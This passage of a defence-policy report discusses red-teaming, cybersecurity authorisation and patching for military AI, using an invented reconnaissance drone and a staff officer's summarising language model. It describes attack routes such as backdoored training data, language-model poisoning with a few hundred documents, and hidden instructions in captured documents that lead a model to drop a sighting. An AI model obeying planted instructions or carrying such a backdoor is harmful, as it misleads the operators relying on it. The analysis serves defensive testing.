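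Questionnaires alone will not reveal over-trust. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate users' workload, fatigue and frustration, but an officer who trusts a model too much will probably report that she is happy with it. Testers can measure over-trust directly by planting errors in some of the summaries and counting how many of the flawed ones she approves when working at operational speed. Suppose one summary in ten is flawed, and she approves 97 per cent of the sound ones and 70 per cent of the flawed ones. About 7.4 per cent of the summaries she approves will contain an error, so her check has reduced the error rate by only about a quarter.

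## Testing resistance to attack

An error rate from trials on ordinary roads describes how a system performs when nobody is trying to fool it. Suppose an improved version of the invented drone's model misses only 0.1 per cent of launchers. By the formula for ordinary trials, testers need about 3,000 launchers in a row without a miss to show a rate that low. An enemy with a copy of the model can use the same formula. If each arrangement of paint and netting has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the model, the enemy has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works by trying 3,000 of them in a simulator, which takes two minutes at 40 milliseconds a picture.

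If 20 launchers pass in a month and that arrangement works on nine in ten, the drone misses 18 of them. Before, it would have missed about one every four years. More flights over ordinary launchers would probably not have revealed the problem, so testers need a red team, people who act as the adversary and deliberately search for failures.

### Five routes of attack

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the study of Air Force testing, uses the term "AI corruption" for any manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that

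- makes its results missing, inaccurate or misleading,
- denies or degrades its use, or
- exposes hidden information about its training or configuration.

The term covers both deliberate manipulation, such as a hacker's attack, and unintentional manipulation, such as fog on a lens. A red team works on the deliberate cases, which the table sorts by route of attack.

| Route | Example | What testers look for | Main defences |
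|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Doctored photographs teach the model a false rule | Photographs of unknown origin; labels that change when one marking appears | Records of origin; test data from a separate source; retraining without suspect data |
| Deceptive inputs | Paint or netting hides a launcher, or a decoy imitates one | How far errors rise when the team may alter vehicles | Training on altered examples; a second kind of sensor |
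| Theft of the model | The enemy recovers a crashed drone, or queries the model until a copy is possible | Whether the team can extract the file, and how many queries a useful copy takes | Encryption; limits on queries; a replacement model in reserve |
| Hidden instructions | Text in a captured document directs a language model to leave out a sighting | Whether planted instructions change a summary or trigger an action | Few permissions; separation of outside text from commands; human approval of actions |
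| Compromised suppliers | Someone tampers with a software library, a purchased model or an update | Whether files match what the supplier built, and whether anyone notices a planted change | Lists of components; digital signatures; checks on the supplier's own systems |

Corrupting the training data is the hardest attack to detect by testing alone. If the doctored photographs make the model worse overall, a test on clean data will show it. The same test will miss a backdoor, and the National Academies regard testing every possible trigger as intractable. They prefer to make the attack difficult by controlling access to the data, and to run a monitor while the model is in use. Testers can then plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether the monitor detects it. An enemy may not need to break in to corrupt the data. If the army retrains the drone's model on film from the front, the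 enemy can influence that film by choosing which vehicles drive past the camera.

The National Academies also find that most published attacks assume unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. But they acknowledge that an attack developed on one model may also work on another, so an enemy could develop an attack on a public vehicle recogniser and then try it on the drone. An enemy could also gain access to the drone's own model if the drone crashed on the enemy's side of the front. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, which a force could keep back until it needed them. For the drone, that would mean paying for a second model, trained on different photographs, that might never be used.

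Hidden instructions work because a language model receives both its orders and the documents it reads as text. For example, a staff officer might ask for a summary of a captured document that contains a sentence worded as an order. Filters catch some of these sentences, but testers should also check what the model could do if it obeyed one. A model that can only write summaries can mislead the officer, but one that can also send messages or change a flight plan could do harm before she reads the summary.

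A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not reveal changes that an attacker made inside the supplier's systems before the supplier signed the file. Testers may therefore need to examine the supplier's development tools as well as the product. For the drone, the suppliers include the firm that labelled the photographs and the publisher of any ready-made model the contractor started from.

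### How cyber testing and AI red teaming fit together

The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February, sets out the current American procedures for cyber testing during development. It requires tests before every decision to authorise a system's use on the department's networks. Each programme sets up a working group before its first contract. The group maps the attack surface (the points where an attacker could get in, cause an effect or take data out) and works out which attacks would damage the mission most. Testers who are independent of the developers then attack the system, the developers fix what they can, and the testers try again.

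If testers know that a component will fail, the manual does not let them leave it out or change the test plan for that reason. These two rules would improve any test programme. The manual also provides for cyber attacks during ordinary performance trials, so the army could measure how many launchers the drone finds while a cyber team interferes with its radio link.

For supplier compromise, testers trace the origin of software, firmware and hardware, and concentrate on the parts that matter most to the mission and are easiest for an adversary to reach. Their reports also cover "white cards", a device from military exercises in which the organisers tell the players to assume that something has happened. For example, the organisers might tell the programme's staff to assume that the labelling firm has had an intruder for six months. The staff would then find out whether they could identify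 the affected photographs, without anyone having to break into the firm.

The manual says little about AI. One row in its list of attack surfaces tells the working group to consider poisoned data, altered analytics and attempts to extract the model. The manual also lists 26 types of test, none of them specific to AI, and calls for AI specialists in the working group "as appropriate". Contractors must deliver items including design information and test reports, but the list does not name training data. A programme could probably follow the whole manual without ever testing the drone against a painted launcher. It may be reasonable for a cyber manual to omit that test, since paint involves no computer, but then some other document has to require it. The obvious place for that requirement would be the standard methods that NSPM-11 ordered, if they appear.

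Cyber testers and AI red teams also need each other's results. In a hypothetical case, cyber testers find that they can copy the drone's model from a maintenance laptop, but rate the flaw as moderate because nothing stops working. A separate AI red team, without a copy of the model, spends a week testing paint and netting and finds nothing that reliably hides a launcher. Both reports look reassuring, but with the copied file the red team might have found a working pattern in an afternoon. Programmes should therefore give each team the other's findings and run at least one exercise from the first break-in through to the battalion's decision.

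Ordinary cyber testing should still be funded first. The National Academies note that software flaws, insiders and weak networks often matter more than the newer AI attacks, and that such flaws are the most likely way to reach an AI component. For example, an enemy who can change labels at the ground station does not need to design a paint scheme to fool the system.

### SABER

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs the main American attempt to build an AI red team for battlefield systems, a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, researchers have usually tried their attacks in simulations or in far tidier conditions than a battlefield, so the real risks "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to produce a model red team, with tools and a process that the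 rest of DoD can adopt, and to try them on ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work had concentrated too heavily on the model, when attackers could also target a system's surroundings, its sensors, its data links or the way it calls on its model. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to possible contractors, Bastian (2025) described six established phases of cyber red teaming but only rough counterparts to the first three for AI. The SABER team is to combine physical tricks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. The programme covers hacking that makes the AI perceive or decide wrongly, but not attacks that merely crash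 a computer.

The plan runs for 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months trying to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and nine months trying to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The last two months are for writing up. Each exercise has experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine, and a score for the red team:

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

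*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights add up to one. A low *P*, *T* or *C* raises the score. The goal for the fourth experiment is a score 40 per cent higher than the first experiment's.

In an invented example with equal weights, the attack halves the vehicle's average speed, so *P* is 0.5, while *T* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.4. The weighted sum is 0.5 and the score is 2. The team could raise the score to 2.8 by cutting *T* and *C* from a combined 1.0 to about 0.57, without slowing the vehicle any further. That is progress, because an attack with lower *T* and *C* is available to more enemies, but readers of the results will need all three figures as well as the score. For the drone, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under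 attack. Using that rate in the formula would lower the red team's score when its attacks succeed, so the formula should use the mission success rate under attack instead.

DARPA has spread the work among several contractors. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 for techniques across all four kinds of attack, and that more awards may follow. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to lead work on physical attacks and take part in field tests. These sums are small for the Pentagon, but the systems under attack already exist and other programmes have paid for them.

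Neither exercise appears to have produced public results by early December 2026, and both may still be under way. If the 24 months began with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would end in about February 2027 and the drone exercise in about November 2027. DARPA may also keep the most useful findings secret, since they would describe how to defeat American vehicles. SABER covers systems that classify and recognise things, so its findings won't resolve questions about the staff officer's language model.

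### Experiments on road signs and training data

Open research gives some idea of what such tests might find. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Earlier researchers had mostly attacked academic models. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the success rate across all the systems was much lower than the earlier work had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after recognising it once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent recognition from the first clear view onwards.

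The same design choice would affect the drone. Suppose it examines five pictures of each vehicle and keeps any launcher label it has given. If a paint scheme fools the model in 80 per cent of pictures, and each result is independent of the others, it would hide a launcher in all five only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). On the same assumption, a decoy that passes for a launcher in just 20 per cent of pictures would produce at least one false label 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Keeping labels therefore makes launchers harder to hide and easier to imitate. Pictures of one vehicle are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but a test of the model on single photographs would miss the effect. This supports Bastian's case for attacking whole systems.

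Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

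These results suggest that the number of doctored items can matter more than their share of the data, so buying more data may not dilute the poison. The experiment used a crude and fairly harmless response, and it doesn't show that 250 photographs would corrupt an image recogniser or that a subtler rule would be as easy to plant. But it does weaken any argument that a data set is safe because only a tiny part of it has an unknown origin.

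### What hardening costs

Hardening a system after finding a weakness may make it worse at its ordinary job. The National Academies observed in 2023 that this trade-off is common and that researchers did not understand it even on standard test sets. The Academies recommended that the Air Force fund research to measure the trade-off under operational conditions.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how a defence against hidden instructions affects task completion in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their system, called CaMeL, one language model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another reads outside documents but cannot take actions. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees, compared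 with 84 per cent for an undefended system. This is a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended system could do. CaMeL can stop a hidden instruction from triggering a message, but a document could still lead the reading model to write a false summary, which is a risk for a headquarters.

Hardening has reduced accuracy more in image recognition. RobustBench, a public comparison of hardened models, includes a common image-recognition model that labels about 76 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. When an attacker can slightly change every pixel, its score falls to zero. A version that Hadi Salman and colleagues hardened in 2020 by training it on altered photographs scores about 64 per cent on ordinary photographs and 35 per cent under attack. By 2023 a much larger hardened model had reached about 79 and 60 per cent. An ordinary model of that size scores about 86 per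 cent on ordinary photographs, so the loss of accuracy from hardening has fallen from about 12 points to 7. These figures apply to slight pixel changes rather than physical alterations such as paint on a roof, so a programme would have to measure the loss again for its own model and the kind of attack it faces.

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. For example, a "certified" recogniser's label can be guaranteed to stay the same whatever an attacker does inside a patch of limited size. The National Academies report that such methods have usually reduced accuracy and taken longer to run, though both have improved recently. Speed matters on a drone whose small computer may have time to process only a few pictures of each vehicle. The guarantee also does not cover changes beyond that patch, and an enemy can paint a larger area.

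The National Academies also cite an OpenAI chart to argue that guardrails make a language model less correct. The chart shows how well GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy before and after its final training, which also taught it to follow instructions. It is therefore weak evidence that guardrails reduce correctness.

### What a red team can show

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier tests had largely used fixed attacks. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The National Academies had already found in 2023 that defences trained against known attacks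 do not work against novel ones.

When deciding whether to accept a system, a programme can use red-team results for comparisons if it fixes the attacker's budget in advance. The budget states how many people attack, for how long, with what money and information, and what they may alter. In a hypothetical test, three teams each get 40 hours, a copy of the drone's model and enough paint for one vehicle. They find patterns that fool the old model after 5, 8 and 11 hours. Three new teams of equal skill then attack the new model with the same budget. Two succeed, after 26 and 31 hours, and the third fails. The new model is probably harder for attackers of this kind to fool, but three teams are too few to estimate precisely how much harder. The result is also weak evidence of how the model would perform against an enemy who can spend six months.

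Testers can also vary one part of the budget to measure its effect. If teams with a copy of the model succeed in eight hours and teams without one need 60, the difference shows the programme how much protecting the file slows an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that SABER's red team will receive different amounts of information about the system, so that officials can examine the effect of access.

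Two teams testing a system separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds ten, with six in common. If every weakness were equally easy to find, there would be about 20 in total (12 × 10 / 6). The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about four. In practice both teams find the easy ones first, so four is probably too low, and both may have missed the enemy's best attack. Still, if the two lists hardly overlap, many more weaknesses probably remain.

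Results from repeated tests are hard to compare because attackers improve between them. Bastian wants to show that a red team with the new tools does better than one without them, but his slides measure progress against the same programme's first experiment. After nine months with one vehicle, a team would probably improve even with its old tools. A second team without the new tools would help to separate the effect of the tools from that of experience. When programmes retest their own systems, better attack tools can make a stronger model look weaker than last year's did. Programmes can correct for this by keeping the old model and attacking it again with the new tools.

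## Obtaining cybersecurity authorisation

A US military unit may not run a system on a defence network until an authorising official has accepted the cybersecurity risk and signed an authority to operate (ATO). This official reads a file that includes results from cyber tests and red-team attacks. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting the agency's data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, turned this duty into a procedure called the Risk Management Framework.

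The framework covers a system as particular people use it for a particular mission, so approval for one mission doesn't extend to another, even if the software is identical. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a hypothetical swarm of AI drones through every step. The invented surveillance drone would go through the same steps.

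### From preparation to monitoring

| Step | What happens for the drone | Paper or data | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The programme manager finds an authorising official and asks what that official expects | A description of the mission, the users and the types of data | Programme manager |
| Categorise | The team rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | A categorisation record | The system's owner proposes and the authorising official approves |
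| Select controls | The team picks safeguards from NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000 | A security plan, with reasons for any departures | Authorising official |
| Implement | The contractor sets up encryption, access limits and logs, and writes operating procedures | Scan results, policies and a list of software components | Programme manager |
| Assess | An assessor checks that the safeguards exist and work | An assessment report and a dated plan for fixing gaps | Security control assessor |
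| Authorise | The official weighs the risk that remains | The whole package | The authorising official signs, signs with conditions or refuses |
| Monitor | The team scans, patches and reports changes | Scan results and at least a yearly review of the controls | The authorising official decides whether the approval still stands |

Finding the right authorising official can take months. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for a field such as aircraft or logistics, and Carroll found no consolidated directory of them. She reports that at least one programme faced a backlog of more than a year. Some managers therefore go "shopping" for any official who has time, and have an incentive to choose one who requires less.

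Categorisation leaves room for judgement. The drone's team might rate integrity high, because a false label could lead to a strike, and confidentiality and availability moderate. It must also decide whether the drone counts as a "national security system", which brings stricter and more expensive requirements. Commanders tend to think their own systems are critical. Programme managers also know that moving up a level halfway through is more disruptive than starting there, so many choose the higher level as a precaution, which adds to the cost of authorisation.

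Several hundred controls usually apply to a military system. Some officials want all of them in place before signing, while others accept a small set of critical ones, and Carroll finds that few write down which they care about. In her scenario, the official insists on all the controls because he fears that the programme will stop its security work once he signs. He has a point, since the signature is his main leverage. But the drone's contractor can't price the work unless someone states the requirements before the contract.

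Assessment varies even more, from a telephone call to a document review or an equipment inspection. Carroll reports that assessors have asked for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud service, and she expects this gap in expertise to widen with AI. Few people understand current threats, the software, the mission and the paperwork together. She argues that assessors who lack that knowledge produce "compliance theater", in which checklists are completed without any real understanding of the risk.

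An authorisation to operate (ATO) can last up to three years. The officials who grant ATOs may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, so an authorisation package is easier to get approved if its format is familiar, however secure the system is. Officials also have an incentive to delay, because they may be held accountable for a breach in a system they approved but not for the consequences of delay.

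### What the Tailoring Guide adds for models and data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts this procedure to AI. It divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer", meaning the computers, cloud services and security software that host the model. Only the infrastructure needs an ATO, but cybersecurity staff must still assess the model and add the evidence to the infrastructure's package, in a process called Assess Only.

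The servers that train the drone's model and the systems that run it in the field need separate authorisations. The guide groups autonomous vehicles with weapon systems, so a drone that flies itself would probably follow the full traditional procedure even though it carries no weapon. The model file could then change without another ATO, because adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization". The authorising official makes the final decision and should require a new authorisation if the risk has changed.

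Suppose the contractor trains a winter model for the drone. Under this rule, the security team can examine the new file and its history while the ground station keeps its approval. Otherwise, the battalion might wait until the end of winter for a new authorisation. But a model that has learned a false rule about roof markings could pass every software scan, because it contains no malicious code. The guide therefore calls for evidence about where the model came from and how its developers trained it, as well as scan results. An assessor would need to look closely at that evidence, especially if the contractor had bought the winter photographs from a new reseller.

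The guide's tables match known attacks to controls and mark whether each control applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. Several of those marked for the model have a clear use on the drone:

- **Provenance:** the contractor keeps a record of who took and labelled each photograph.
- **Integrity checks:** the ground station compares the model's digital fingerprint with that of the approved file.
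- **Retention of previous configurations:** the unit keeps the old model, so that it can go back if the new one fails.
- **Tainting:** engineers plant a marker that would help to show whether someone had stolen the data.

Security repairs can also change how a model behaves. If a scan finds a serious flaw in the infrastructure, the administrators must fix it and the data scientists must then retest the model. If nobody can fix the flaw before deployment, the official can refuse approval or record the reasons for accepting the risk and a plan for dealing with it.

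These tables are guidance, and each organisation chooses the controls it finds appropriate and feasible. The Department of Defense also concedes that there is no single answer to how much cybersecurity evidence is enough. Two officials could therefore read the guide carefully and still ask the drone's contractor for different controls or evidence.

### Accuracy and safety remain open

Under the guide, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. The model's test results also go into the security package. A commander who sees error rates in a signed package might wrongly assume that somebody has approved those rates.

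In the earlier assurance case, the drone's model missed 11 in 100 launchers near dusk. An official could know this and still properly sign the ATO if the encryption, access controls and monitoring were acceptable. The ground station would then send wrong labels over a secure network. The ATO would not show that the analyst had 40 seconds to check each label, or that the battalion flew the drone only in daylight. The testers, the safety authority and the commander are responsible for those questions.

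### The construct announced in 2025

The Pentagon announced a new approach, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, on 24 September 2025, according to Friedman (2025), in *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring*. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) presents it as the successor to the older framework. In its announcement, the Department of War blamed that framework for relying on static checklists and manual work, which slowed delivery and still left systems vulnerable. The construct has five phases:

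1. **Design:** engineers build security into the system's architecture.
2. **Build:** they implement the secure design as the system reaches initial operating capability, when the first units can use it.
3. **Test:** testers carry out comprehensive validation and stress tests before full operating capability.
4. **Onboard:** the programme switches on automated monitoring at deployment.
5. **Operations:** dashboards and alerts show threats as they appear.

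The construct mainly changes the timing of security work. Under the older framework, the work leads up to a single decision, and the approval then lasts until it expires. The construct ties the work to the stages of development and aims for constant monitoring. Its ten principles also include automation, reuse of other programmes' assessments and a focus on the controls that matter most. That focus would help the drone's manager a great deal if officials published their lists of these controls, as Carroll recommends.

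The order of the phases is a little worrying for AI. As announced, initial operating capability comes in the second phase and the comprehensive tests in the third, so the first battalion could be using the drone before anyone had finished those tests. The announcement is short and may have simplified the sequence, and detailed instructions could require earlier tests. A few months of limited use might do little harm with a conventional program, but the drone's first users would be relying on labels from a model whose weaknesses nobody had fully explored.

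The older framework remains in place. The website of CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, directs readers to Instruction 8510.01, which establishes the Risk Management Framework as policy. The library of the DoD CIO, the department's chief information officer, lists guides for fitting the framework into each acquisition route. Web pages often lag behind policy, but Carroll also treated the framework as the governing procedure in August 2026, almost a year after the announcement. The Tailoring Guide dates from two months before the construct and relies on the older framework throughout. For now, a programme manager would be wise to prepare the traditional package and also build the automated monitoring that the construct calls for.

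### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which sets annual defence policy, became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the defense secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI across the department. The policy must cover attacks specific to AI, including prompt injection, model theft by extraction, and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in a saved model file. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and training requirements for staff. A report on how well current practices work was due by 31 August 2026. The report must assess, among other things, the risk from AI software that staff use without permission.

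*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework for contractors in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, with the strictest requirements for the most capable AI systems. The department must then write the framework into its contract rules. For the drone, the section's broad definition of what contractors must protect covers the trained model, the photographs and the software that tests whether the model is trustworthy. Including the test software makes sense, because an enemy who altered it could hide a corrupted model.

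The definition of who must protect these things is narrower, covering only firms that have an agreement with the Defense Department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The reseller of the drone's photographs has an agreement only with the contractor, so the rules would apply to it only if the contractor passed them on. The framework has to cover supply chain risks, including poisoned data, so it could be written to close this gap.

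Section 1513 also requires the secretary to weigh the harm of slowing AI down against the benefit of each additional security requirement, whereas authorising officials have little reason to consider delay. The section doesn't specify how to weigh a month without the drone against a smaller chance of theft. It sets a date for a progress report but not for finishing the framework.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* assigns model performance to a different body, a cross-functional team that is to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's analysis, gives June 2027 as the deadline and lists performance, testing, security and ethics among the framework's contents. The framework could supply part of the evidence that an ATO lacks. But it will then cover security alongside the policy and contractor rules of the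 other two sections, and somebody will have to keep all three consistent.

These sections do not change how long an authorising official may take, but other parts of the act do. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1521 as adding mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems. AFCEA reports that chief information officers must also set up an expedited review for software and hardware seeking an ATO. The cloud timelines would help with the drone's training servers, but probably not with the computer on the drone.

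### How long authorisation takes

An ATO can take 12 to 18 months, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine. The article does not say which systems this range covers or who measured it, and "can take" describes slow cases rather than an average. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, by a naval officer (Courtney, 2026), puts the usual time at three to six months "or longer" in all three services it examines. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or portal access.

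These figures may describe similar experiences, because people start counting at different points. Suppose the drone's manager signs the contract on 1 January. The contractor receives clear security requirements on 1 July and submits a package on 1 December. The official's staff return it as incomplete, and the contractor resubmits it on 1 March the following year. The official signs the authorisation on 1 June. The manager counts 17 months, the contractor 11, and the official three from the day the complete package arrived. A reform that halved the official's time would cut the manager's wait by only six weeks.

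Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline data and found none, either for the whole process or for any step. She concluded from practitioners' accounts that a new company loses most of its time before and during the early steps, while it looks for an official and works out the requirements. That seems plausible, but the accounts are not a representative sample. An agency could settle this with little effort by recording the dates on which each programme enters and leaves each step.

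The lack of a baseline also makes it impossible to say how much time the faster routes save. Claims such as "ATO in a day" or "90-day authorization" nearly all come from programmes that already had automated tools, an earlier approval and a relationship with an official. A programme can do much of the work in advance by building on a platform the government has already authorised. Carroll reports that such a platform can satisfy more than 80 per cent of the controls for software designed to run on it. If 400 controls applied to the drone's ground-station software, fewer than 80 would be left for the contractor. The drone itself would benefit less, because a cloud platform can't protect an aircraft that crashes in enemy-held territory.

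Courtney considers even three months incompatible with the defense secretary's instruction to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The conflict may be smaller than he suggests. Under the Tailoring Guide, a new model on an authorised system needs an assessment but usually not an ATO. Thirty days might be enough for that assessment if the supplier is open about how it trained the model and the official agrees that the risk has not changed. Authorising a new host would still take months, unless the Pentagon's new board for removing barriers waived some of the requirements.

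Delay can also be deadly. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who "firmly believed" that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while fixes were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's recollection, without details that an outsider could check. But the procedure does have this weakness, because the faulty software stays in use until the fix is authorised.

### Continuous authorisation

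A periodic ATO fits badly with software that changes every few weeks. Katie Arrington, who was acting as the department's chief information officer when it announced the construct, compared an ATO to a snapshot of something that keeps moving. A continuous authorisation stays in force as long as monitoring shows the risk remains acceptable, so the programme can release updates without waiting for a new authorisation each time.

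Programmes seeking continuous authorisation must still wait for an initial ATO. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate Implementation Playbook* (2025), from a non-profit group that brings together government and industry, lists it among the conditions. The Defense Department also expects active cyber defence and continuous monitoring. When it published the Tailoring Guide, the department had criteria for conventional software teams but had not yet settled the specific requirements for AI.

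Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll finds that programmes still rarely achieve it, because it takes money, automation and staff that few of them planned for. Security centres may also ask for administrator access to an application they don't understand, and could shut it down by mistake. For the drone, most of the alerts would concern logins, altered files and unusual network traffic. A new paint scheme that hid launchers would trigger none of them, so the authorisation would stay in force while the model missed nearly every launcher.

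### Reciprocity

Suppose the army has already authorised the drone, and an air force base wants to use it to guard its perimeter. Reciprocity would let the air force's official use the army's evidence. The model's fingerprint, the origin of the photographs and the encryption tests should carry over. Evidence about who can log in, how the unit stores the drones and which network they join would not, because these differ at the base. The guide therefore calls for the receiving official to check the existing package against the new use.

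Officials struggle to do even this. Carroll gives three reasons: organisations ask for different controls and formats, they can't search one another's files, and officials gain nothing by accepting someone else's judgement. A programme may find it easier to start again and upload many of the same documents. Courtney adds that an approval for the army's office network does not carry over to its equipment in the field, so a programme can need several assessments even within the army. War on the Rocks says Congress wrote cross-service reciprocity into law, but calls it "largely aspirational" in practice.

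Carroll would reverse the burden of proof for defined classes of system that meet published critical controls. An ATO from any military or intelligence official would allow their use across the services. Nuclear command systems, new fighter aircraft and some others would be excluded. This would remove much repeated work, but it would also make it more tempting to seek out a lenient official, since one careless approval would apply across the services. To guard against this, Carroll proposes continuous automated attacks by AI red teams to find weaknesses the first official missed. The services would need good evidence that these tools work on systems like the drone before letting them replace a second official's review.

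### The British alternative

Under Britain's Secure by Design approach, the project's senior owner, rather than an accreditor, remains responsible for cyber risk. The Ministry of Defence's principles include managing risk continually, addressing supply chain security and maintaining the system until disposal.

If someone found a flaw in the drone 14 months into a three-year American ATO, the programme would report it, and the authorising official would decide whether the approval still stood. A British owner would have to decide what to do about the risk and defend the decision afterwards. That could be quicker, because the owner knows the project and doesn't have to wait in a queue. But the owner also has an interest in keeping the drone in service. Continuous authorisation brings the American timetable closer to the British one while keeping a decision-maker outside the project.

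The difference also matters when allies share equipment. An American official considering a British drone might find no accreditation certificate to recognise and would then have to read the underlying evidence. That would take longer than accepting a certificate, but American officials already tend to do it with one another's authorisation packages. A British project that wants American customers should therefore keep its test results, data records and risk decisions in a form that outsiders can follow.

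## Deciding when security and safety requirements conflict

An authorising official may want a programme to fix a security flaw today, while the safety authority wants three weeks of tests first. Each is responsible for one kind of risk and has little reason to consider the other. Most conflicts like this have a workable compromise if somebody compares the two risks on the same scale. How much control a supplier may keep over its model is harder to settle, and the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in court over that question for most of 2026.

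### Urgent patches and retesting

Suppose a software firm announces a flaw in the operating system of the hypothetical drone's ground station and releases a patch. The security argument for installing it at once is that attackers also read the announcement and can exploit the flaw in unpatched systems. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. Two months later, the attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England because many computers still lacked the patch.

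The safety argument for testing patches first is that they can also do harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A bad patch to the drone system could cause less obvious harm, such as slowing the ground station so that labels reach the analyst too late.

In an invented case, security staff put the chance that an enemy exploits the flaw at 0.2 per cent a day. Retesting takes 20 days, and engineers think that an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of causing equal harm. The risk of waiting is the chance of at least one successful attack in 20 days:

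1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰ ≈ 3.9 per cent

Installing the patch immediately carries a risk of 2 per cent, so the programme should patch now. The choice reverses at the daily chance *p* that makes the two risks equal:

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.02, so *p* = 1 − 0.98^(1/20) ≈ 0.1 per cent

Waiting is safer below about 0.1 per cent a day. It would also be safer at 0.2 per cent a day if the testers could finish within ten days.

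The break-even point is probably more useful than the answer, because nobody can measure the daily chance precisely. Security staff only have to judge whether that chance is above or below 0.1 per cent, or about 3 per cent a month. For publicly known flaws, they can start from the estimates that FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, publishes of the chance that somebody anywhere will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The chance that an enemy will exploit it in one army's ground station could be quite different.

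A short regression test may be better than either course. It repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether the change broke anything. Suppose a three-day version would catch three out of four harmful patches.

| Choice | Risk of attack before the patch | Risk from the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the full 20-day retest | 3.9% | 0% (assumed) | 3.9% |
| Patch now | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
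| Test for three days, then patch | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

These simplified sums treat the two harms as equal, but if a bad patch would do twice as much damage as an attack, patching now would become slightly worse than waiting. They also hold the daily chance of attack constant. Attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to locate the flaw, so the chance may rise after the patch is released. If it were 0.1 per cent for five days and 0.5 per cent for the next 15, the risk of waiting would be 7.7 per cent.

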